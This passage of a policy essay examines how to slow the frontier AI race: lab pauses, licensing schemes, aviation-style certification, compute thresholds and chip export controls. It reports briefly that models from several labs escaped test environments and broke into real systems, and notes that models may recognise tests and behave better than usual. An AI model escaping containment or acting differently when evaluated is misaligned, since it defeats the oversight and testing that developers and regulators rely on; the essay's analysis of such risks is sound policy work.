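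There are also clear cases of restraint. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors, though only after this incident.

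Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delay did not follow an incident. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. The delay will last longer if Amodei is not satisfied by January.

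Anthropic took several other steps around the same time:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. This is separate from the training delay, as is an earlier decision to limit its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on both.
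- It let in outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

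Some of this is expensive, and a company that thought only about its position in the race probably wouldn't do it. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. So a lab may be getting faster overall even while it gives up some speed.

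### Why one lab's restraint buys so little

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay is large relative to Anthropic's lead, but it does much less to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

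The six-week pause amounts to a delay of only a few days because pretraining is only one part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments, improving later stages of training and using existing models to speed up their research, then apply what they learn when pretraining starts in January. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause fell at a point in the company's cycle when it would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, but an evaluator inside the company might be able to.

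The 14-day wait should do more, because it applies again to each new model and so slows the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The same group gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
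| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate how long a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. They say the effect is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but even the 60-day wait would gain a year only if the estimates were too low by a factor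 of three or more.

Competition also limits how long one lab can postpone the first dangerous model by delaying its own work. The limit is its lead over the next lab, which among American companies is a few months at most. Suppose that one lab will build a dangerous model in 10 months and the next lab in 12. If the leader delays by one month, the first dangerous model arrives in month 11. If it delays by six months, the model arrives in month 12, because the second lab builds it. If only the second lab delays, the date doesn't change.

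A lab's caution can still help even if another lab builds the first dangerous model. It makes the cautious lab's own models less likely to do harm, and better security makes them harder for a less careful group to steal. But gaining time for the whole field requires several labs to wait together, which is the best argument for an organisation with the power to make them wait.

### Do labs also compete to be safer?

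Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a "race to the bottom", but thinks it can be counteracted by a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and the market pushes others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

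He does not name the practices or the companies, so his account is hard to check. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a safety practice that mattered little to their choice.

The spread of safety policies is better evidence. Since Anthropic published its policy in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them in law. But labs can also follow each other in weakening their commitments, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy as an excuse to do so.

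The race to the top probably works best for practices that are visible and easy to adopt. Publishing a policy takes a company little effort and may help it recruit. Anthropic's commitment to match a rival's safeguards fits this pattern, since it applies only when the cost is comparable and doesn't require a delay. Slowing down is different, because a lab that copies a rival's pause loses some of the advantage that pause would have given it. It was encouraging that other chief executives agreed in September, but agreeing in public also takes little effort, and the test will be whether any of them delays a training run because Anthropic did.

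Amodei also admits that the race to the top works better if the careful company is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's strategy prompts others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if Anthropic's own safety standard is too low. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them argue it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Neither side can show what the other labs would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

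### Causes that would remain without rivals

Even if every lab trusted the others to wait, some might still act unsafely because their leaders underestimate the danger. Amodei believes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, and that nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, a lab that shares Amodei's view could go too fast without realising it, even if it had no competitors. Amodei also had a reason besides competition for not backing a slowdown earlier. He writes that when people first proposed one in 2023, it "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

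Overconfidence can also feed a race. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if another lab does. In that case, Anthropic dropping out would make everyone less safe. The leaders of every lab can reason this way about their own company, and they can't all be right. A rival's promise to be careful won't help much if they doubt its competence, but an outside assessment of each lab's safeguards might.

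Poor engineering is another cause. CyberScoop reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments, and some broke into real systems. OpenAI responded to its own incident by isolating its test systems more strictly and tightening their network access and permissions. Hurried engineers may make more such mistakes, but an unhurried lab can also fail to contain a model that is better at hacking than its staff expected. Either explanation could account for so many companies having the same problem. More time would help only if the labs spent it on containment, so an agreement on pace would also need engineering standards.

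Investors could push a lab to hurry even if it had no rivals, since they want growth soon. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such offering on record, and OpenAI has also filed to go public. So far there is little sign that investors punish caution. Both companies were calling for the option of a slowdown when they filed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption may have affected the price. Investors might also react very differently to a year's delay than to six weeks. The organisation could not stop shareholders wanting quick growth, but if its rules bound every lab, a chief executive could tell them that the delay was compulsory and that no competitor was gaining from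 it.

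## How would licensing of frontier AI work?

Licensing is the most direct way for the law to impose a delay on every lab, because labs have to wait for permission, whereas companies can sell most products unless a regulator or a court steps in. Licensing also gives a regulator with weak inspections the heavy threat it needs, since a lab that loses its licence could lose its whole frontier business.

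### What could need a licence

A regulator could license the company, the computers it uses, or any of several steps in a model's life.

| What needs a licence | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Weak security or a record of broken rules, before any one model becomes dangerous | A dangerous model from a lab that qualified |
| The data centre | Unlicensed labs that need many chips | A training run split among several small sites |
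| The training run | A dangerous model before anyone can use or steal it | Abilities that nobody predicted, and models that need little compute |
| Internal use | A model that escapes during tests, or that helps to build its successor | Misuse by customers |
| Release | Misuse by customers | Everything that happens inside the lab beforehand |

Trager, Harack and colleagues suggest in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that countries license labs, data centres and models together, so that each licence covers some of the gaps in the others. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to refuse compute to unlicensed labs, account for every chip they bought, and report customers who were training frontier models. Those reports would help regulators notice a lab splitting one large training run among several suppliers.

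Internal use is the most important step to license if the aim is to slow the race. If only release needs a licence, a lab waiting three months for permission to release a model can use it to build the next one in the meantime. But internal use is also the hardest step to police, because outsiders can't see it unless someone gives them access.

A regulator needs to take special care before it lets a lab release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can order a company to switch off a service that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of strangers have downloaded, so any refusal has to come before release.

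### One model's path through the process

Suppose a lab plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a country that licenses training, internal use and release. The steps below combine several proposals.

1. **Notice.** Before training starts, the lab tells the regulator how it will train the model, on what data and on which computers. Trager and colleagues want regulators to be able to check that the run really took place on those computers.
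2. **Risk assessment.** The lab explains what harm the model might do and how it would prevent it. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, names four risks to cover: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
3. **Tests.** Outside evaluators examine the model. Anthropic would give them the unredacted risk report, access to the lab's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions.
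4. **Conditions.** The regulator might allow internal use only on isolated computers, or release only to selected customers.
5. **Approval.** Officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, defines acceptable mitigation as enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
6. **Monitoring.** The lab reports serious incidents, within 15 days under Anthropic's framework, and updates its risk report every six months. If it changes the model substantially, it applies again.
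7. **Suspension.** An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the government, which can halt training, internal use or release. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for the evaluator's referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding.
8. **Appeal.** The lab asks for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court.

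The FRONTIER Act includes most of these steps but does not require approval, so a developer could go ahead unless the government stopped it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't finish a review on time. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish its reviews on time, they would become a formality. Under a true licence, labs would have to wait for approval, so a staff shortage would delay their releases.

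How long labs wait for a licence also affects the race. A fixed minimum wait slows every lab equally, whereas granting a licence as soon as the evidence is good enough rewards careful labs.

### When a model should need a licence

Most proposals use training compute to decide which models to cover. A lab can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check it against the chips and time used. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

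Suppose a model needs a licence if its training uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶. If the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, a lab could reach it without a licence after 16 months. A tenfold fall, or about 3.3 halvings, would take about 27 months.

The eight-month figure matches a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on language models built between 2012 and 2023. The estimate's plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which means the tenfold fall would take 17 to 47 months. AI systems now do much more of the research, so the current rate may be faster.

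Proposed compute thresholds already differ by a factor of 100. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ FLOP as an example in 2023, Anthropic's framework uses 10²⁵ and the FRONTIER Act uses 10²⁶. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, that gap equals more than four years of progress.

A regulator would have to divide its threshold by about 2.8 every year to keep covering the same abilities. That would bring in more and more companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists. It would have to raise the threshold as the leading labs' training runs grew to keep covering only those labs. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold, which suits a law about frontier labs but not one about dangerous abilities. An organisation worried about both racing and catastrophe might need one threshold that rises and another that falls.

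A capability threshold avoids the problem because it applies to what a model can do, such as giving a novice useful help with a biological weapon. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has built and tested it. The two kinds of threshold therefore work best together. The compute threshold determines which models evaluators must test, and the test results determine what the lab may do next. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

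Some proposals also set a minimum company size. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed outside verifier only for developers that have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These minimums spare small companies the paperwork, but under the FRONTIER Act a well-funded new lab with no product to sell could build a leading model without a verifier.

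### Who would issue the licences

The organisation could license labs itself. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have come close to this, with authority over every project above a threshold. All labs would face the same examiners, so no government could go easy on its own companies. But the examiners would learn valuable secrets, and the countries with the most to lose from this would have to let them in.

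Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification instead. It works in three layers:

- The organisation sets minimum standards and audits countries. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can actually enforce them.
- Each certified country licenses and inspects its own labs and data centres.
- Certified countries restrict trade with the rest. They refuse products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and they may also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them.

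In the stronger version of the scheme, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. With the restrictions already in law, punishment happens by default, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. However, this treaty-like commitment is harder to start, and if one important market left, others might follow.

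A small country may not be able to afford a regulator that understands frontier AI. The organisation could inspect that country's companies as a paid or shared service, though the country's own authorities would still have to punish violations. Larger countries would keep foreign inspectors away from their labs' secrets, but the people who write the standards still need to know something about how labs build their models. Trager and colleagues suggest protecting this information the way the IAEA protects the intelligence that governments share with it, by limiting who sees it and punishing leaks. They don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

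The organisation's legal form also remains open. It could belong to the UN, or be an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies. Its board might reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology. That would make it easier for those countries to join, but also to resist an unfavourable audit.

Direct licensing would give the organisation more control over labs, but jurisdictional certification seems much more likely to get started because it would require governments to give up less. Its success would then depend on whether the organisation could refuse to certify a country that hosts a frontier lab.

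### What aviation shows about certifying countries

Civil aviation is the closest working model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. It publishes the results but does not license pilots or planes and cannot ground them. National governments enforce the standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can limit or prohibit flights to the United States by airlines from countries that fail. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards.

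When the FAA downgrades a country, that country's airlines can usually keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexico was downgraded from May 2021 until September 2023, when its regulator satisfied the FAA again. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and it can ban every airline from a country whose regulator it does not trust. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, began to readmit them in 2009 and cleared the last of them in June 2018.

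Some countries fail audits because they lack skilled staff, so ICAO also helps them improve. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. An AI organisation would need to offer similar help, or its audits would mostly exclude poor countries.

Flying has become far safer, but it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that a passenger's risk of death has halved about every ten years, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The decline was already well under way when the FAA began assessing foreign regulators in 1992 and ICAO began regular audits in 1999. Aircraft and training were also improving. A British aviation official told Trager and colleagues that much of the safety benefit comes from regulators, airlines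 and airports working together. The Mexican and Indonesian cases are stronger evidence that restrictions can make a government fix its regulator than that restrictions prevent crashes.

Regulating AI this way is harder than regulating aviation, for two reasons. A country can keep an airline out by refusing to let its planes land, whereas users can reach a model from almost anywhere. The major powers also all want safe air travel, but Trager and colleagues expect them to disagree about AI, partly because some would use inspections to learn what their rivals' labs can do.

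Aviation's penalties also fall mainly on countries that need access to American or European airports. In AI, the United States is home to most of the frontier labs, so it would be both the country most in need of a strict audit and the hardest for others to cut off.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX showed

In October 2018, four months after the European Union lifted its last ban on Indonesian airlines, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346. A central cause was MCAS, flight-control software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Even a perfect audit of Indonesia's regulator would not have found this fault, because it was in an American aircraft that the FAA had approved.

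The FAA lacks the staff and expertise to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA received information about the system in fragments. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that this made it hard for FAA staff to recognise what MCAS could do, and reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

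AI regulators would be tempted to delegate for the same reason, since most of the experts work for the labs. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on evaluators whose pay or career depends on the company they examine, and of overlooking changes made after the first assessment. A lab can make a model more capable with further training or new tools, so a licence that covered only the original version could soon be out of date.

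The case also shows why it helps to have several regulators. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval, but they could still act on their own. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. A certified country should likewise keep the power to suspend a foreign model that the model's home regulator has approved. After the crashes, Congress still let manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA, but it tightened the agency's control over them.

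### What the law requires now

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a lab to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. China comes closer by requiring companies to register public chatbots after a security assessment, but those rules are largely about content.

In the United States, the main binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, as summarised by Anthropic in its endorsement, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report before they deploy a powerful new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and give the state confidential summaries of the risks of models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. At federal level,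 an executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and sent to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has stronger remedies. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

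An international standard would have to reconcile these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and American states agree on the broad outline but differ on key definitions and whom to cover, and that such details have often held up legislation.

Amodei's November essay goes well beyond any of them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

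| Principle | What Amodei wants | What American state law has now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Reports before release; confidential summaries on internal use in California |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release and internal training | Outside audits in Illinois |
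| Embedded evaluators | A legal duty to admit them | No requirement |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one | No requirement |
| Pacing | Thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety has kept up with capability | No requirement |

Tests that can block training would come close to a licence. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

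### How Anthropic's draft bill differs from a licence

Anthropic had been asking Congress for something weaker. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block or reverse their release. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated, which Politico published on 16 October, would have made it hard to block a model.

Under the draft, the government could act only against an imminent risk that more than 50 people would be killed or seriously injured, or that damage would exceed $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce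 Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an order would last 45 days.

| | A licence | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
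|---|---|---|---|
| **If the government does nothing** | The lab waits | The lab may proceed | The lab may proceed |
| **Who can stop a model** | The regulator | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court |
| **Who must make the case** | The lab | The Secretary | The Commerce Department |
| **Who approves evaluators** | The regulator, in most proposals | The government | Evaluators certify themselves |

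Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI worries about self-certification, and told his followers that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had itself warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them to labs at random. It had also listed court enforcement as only one of several options. Policy Gradients defends government-licensed private verifiers because each would build a track record and the work could attract former lab engineers. That argument supports the FRONTIER Act more than it supports Anthropic's draft.

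The draft would also have overridden state frontier laws without giving the Commerce Department the power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. But Hashim considers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the language on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft also left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. The November principles address many of the critics' objections, but they are an outline, and lawmakers have already seen what Anthropic was prepared to accept.

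### Can a regulator license a model that nobody can prove safe?

Aircraft regulators can test a wing until it breaks, but the Institute for Security and Technology objects that AI evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even a model's usefulness for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Defining terms is also a problem. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still haven't settled which incidents must be reported. If new federal rules displaced state laws before the tests were ready, there might be no working regulation for a time.

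One reply is that a regulator can check many useful things without proving a model safe, such as whether the lab has protected its weights, given evaluators enough time and told the truth in its reports. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could act only on failures of this kind, or when the risk assessment or an independent evaluator found a significant risk. This keeps officials from acting on a hunch, but a lab could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

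Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If evaluators get a model to plan a workable biological attack, the regulator has good grounds to refuse a licence. If they can't, the model may be harmless, or the evaluators may have lacked skill or time, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. A good result is therefore stronger support for a limited release with close monitoring than for full approval. Trager and colleagues think countries could already agree on some such tests, such as whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, without exposing the labs' most valuable secrets.

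When the evidence is this weak, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove an imminent disaster, which it often could not do, so the model would stay on sale. If a licence instead required the lab to prove its model safe, the lab would fail and the licence would amount to a ban. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two by comparing benefits with risks, but evaluators would have to guess at both.

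A rule meant only to slow the race can avoid much of this difficulty. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, a regulator would need to know when a lab finished a model, whether the model was much more capable than the last one, and what the lab used it for during the wait. Those facts are hard to collect from outside the lab, but the regulator would not have to judge whether the model is safe.

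## What could be withheld from labs and countries that break the rules?

A government can enforce a licence against a lab on its own territory, but an international organisation has no police to send into a country that ignores it. It could offer a bargain instead: members accept limits on what they build, and in return they get something that outsiders do not. This is conditional access. A country does better by joining if

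value of access > cost of compliance + expected gain from racing outside.

Suppose access to the members' chips and models is worth 100 a year to some country. If it joins, it loses 20 by following the rules and gives up the 30 it expects to gain by racing while the members hold back. It joins, because 100 is more than 50. If it could replace 40% of what it would lose by staying out, that loss would fall to 60, and it would still join. But if it also sees a one-in-four chance that the members would never carry out their threat to withhold access, its expected loss falls to 45, and it stays out.

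Stricter rules increase both the burden of membership and the gain from staying outside. Safety tests are a small burden on a country, but a year's pause is a much larger one, and the longer the members wait, the more an outsider gains by going ahead. The value of access to chips stays the same, so access that keeps countries in a club with modest rules may not keep them in one that demands a long pause.

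### What penalties achieved in a climate model

Climate policy has a similar problem, because each country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world benefits. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) simulated 15 regions deciding whether to join a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 per ton, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in all 15 regions. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to work well. At $100, some regions stayed out even at 10%, the highest tariff tested, because complying had become very expensive and the penalty for staying out had not grown to match. At medium tariffs, so few regions joined at $100 that the world's average carbon price was lower than when the club required $50.

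In one of his examples, the United States decides whether to join the other rich countries at a price of $25. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff. With the tariff, it avoids $15.6 billion in trade losses and gains $36.7 billion from the tariffs it can charge the remaining outsiders.

So most of the American incentive in that example comes from penalising others. Withholding chips instead hurts the country that does it, because its companies lose sales and will always have a reason to want exceptions. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but China can, because factories elsewhere depend on materials it supplies. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to China to restart shipments of those materials.

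One advantage of a chip club over a tariff club is that it needs fewer members to be effective. A handful of countries can stop the supply of advanced chips, while tariffs hurt little until many countries charge them.

### What the members control

| Good | Who controls it | How quickly it can stop | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few designers and manufacturers, and their governments | New sales at once; delivered chips work for years | Huawei's chips; smuggling |
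| Chipmaking machines | Firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | New sales at once; the effect takes years | Older machines, at higher cost |
| Cloud computing | Data centre owners and their governments | As soon as the owner closes the account | Other data centres; a lab's own chips |
| Frontier models | The labs and their home governments | Almost at once | Open-weight models; distillation |
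| Customers | Governments of large markets | After a legal process | Other markets |
| Safety research and shared profits | The members | Future results and payments at once; past ones never | A lab's own research and income |

Chips are the most powerful thing the members could withhold, because so few companies can make them. O'Keefe (2024) notes in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the circuits on those chips.

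China's best substitute comes from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, the leading American designer. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Export controls keep Huawei's manufacturer from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and China probably won't make its own until after 2030. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, its output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

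The data centres show a similar gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The estimate is based on satellite images of the cooling equipment and on Huawei's chip sales, and the plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100s' worth of computing power by early 2028.

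Other countries have even fewer alternatives to American chips. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China. A country that lost access to American chips therefore could not simply buy Chinese ones.

But these figures overstate how much power withholding chips would give over China. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most about a year behind American ones, despite the enormous gap in chip production. China has chip designers other than Huawei, and Chinese labs have also used American chips.

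Cutting off chips also takes effect slowly. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, told companies in May that legitimate data centre operators could keep using chips they already had.

Cloud computing is easier to withdraw, because the chips stay with their owner. A club that wanted to be able to cut off a new member could rent it computing power instead of selling it hardware. The owner would have to know who its customers were, which governments have only begun to require. American law stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but did not stop them from renting the same chips in other countries. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that, under a rule that took effect on 16 November 2026, overseas data centres must identify the end users when they serve companies from China,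 Russia and several other countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that operators must check who owns or controls their customers, and that sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences.

The rule followed a case that shows why an outsider might doubt the threat. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reported. A year earlier, the United States widened its export controls in September, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November,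 according to the Federal Register (2025). A threat that depends on the state of trade talks is worth much less than its face value, and in the example above a discount of a quarter was enough to change the country's decision.

### Why models are harder to withhold

Governments can cut off access to a frontier model faster than they can withhold anything else on the list, as long as the model runs only on the lab's computers. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed this. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI also agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners.

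However, outsiders can use models that are almost as good. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that several of the best Chinese models are open-weight and that even prominent American developers now build products on them. These companies choose Chinese models for some purposes even though they can use American ones. A country outside the club could also use the Chinese models, and nobody could take its copies away.

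Access to a frontier model is therefore worth only as much as that model's lead over the best free one. If the free model is six months behind, membership gives a country a six-month lead that it must keep renewing. That may matter a great deal for defending computer networks against attackers with newer models, but very little for translating documents. A club would lose even this lead if one of its own labs released a frontier model's weights.

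Outsiders can also use distillation to learn from models they can't download. They train a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

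A distillation project that collects only five thousand answers would be hard for a lab to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors, but distillation is not illegal. American officials complained about it to Chinese regulators in July. According to one US official, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

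People disagree about how much distillation weakens exclusion. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities, and the developer still needs powerful chips. It also cannot begin until the leading model exists. Distillation is therefore better suited to following the leading labs closely than to overtaking them, but a close follower may be enough to make those labs hurry.

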